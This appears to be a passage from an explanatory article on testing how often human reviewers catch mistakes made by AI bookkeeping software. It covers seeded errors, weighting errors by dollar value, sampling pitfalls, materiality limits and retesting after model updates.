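The overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors that the tester chose. In an earlier example, a better model made 5 mechanical, 20 conceptual and 10 missing-fact errors a month. At the rates in the table, reviewers would catch about 18 of those 35, or 53%, so the test's 65% would overstate the catch rate for the firm's actual books.

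The intervals for each kind of error are wide, so a firm that needs to know how often reviewers catch conceptual errors should plant more of them. Planting more wrong digits adds little once the firm knows that reviewers catch nearly all of them.

Weighting errors by value can change the catch rate even more. In the month when reviewers caught 36 of about 75 errors, they caught 48% by number. If one of the 39 they missed was the $12,000 machine, and every other error, caught or missed, was a $150 purchase recorded in the wrong expense account, they would have caught $5,400 out of $23,100 by value, or 23%. Measured by effect on profit, their catch rate would be zero, because the small errors only moved costs between expense accounts.

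A small random sample is a poor way to discover such an error. If the second person redoes 200 of 1,964 approved entries, they have about a 10% chance of including the machine. The estimate of the money involved will be far too low if the sample misses it and far too high if the sample includes it, because scaling up to the whole month turns one $12,000 mistake into almost $118,000 of mistakes. The PCAOB has auditors individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one whose error alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement, the largest error they can accept in that account. They then sample the rest and add the two results.

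The firm also has to decide, before it sees the results, how large an error must be to matter. For a company with a profit of $37,600 that is about to apply for a loan, a $2,000 error in profit might be a sensible limit. The firm can then report how many errors above that amount its reviewers caught, alongside the overall catch rate. It should add up the errors without letting them cancel, since a $3,000 overstatement and a $3,000 understatement leave the total correct but two accounts wrong.

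Each result applies to a particular combination of software, reviewer and client. The PCAOB lists changes in staff and in the volume or type of transactions among the factors that make a control riskier to rely on. A new AI model can suddenly change the mix of errors, so a firm should test again with new seeded errors after a major update instead of waiting for the annual test.
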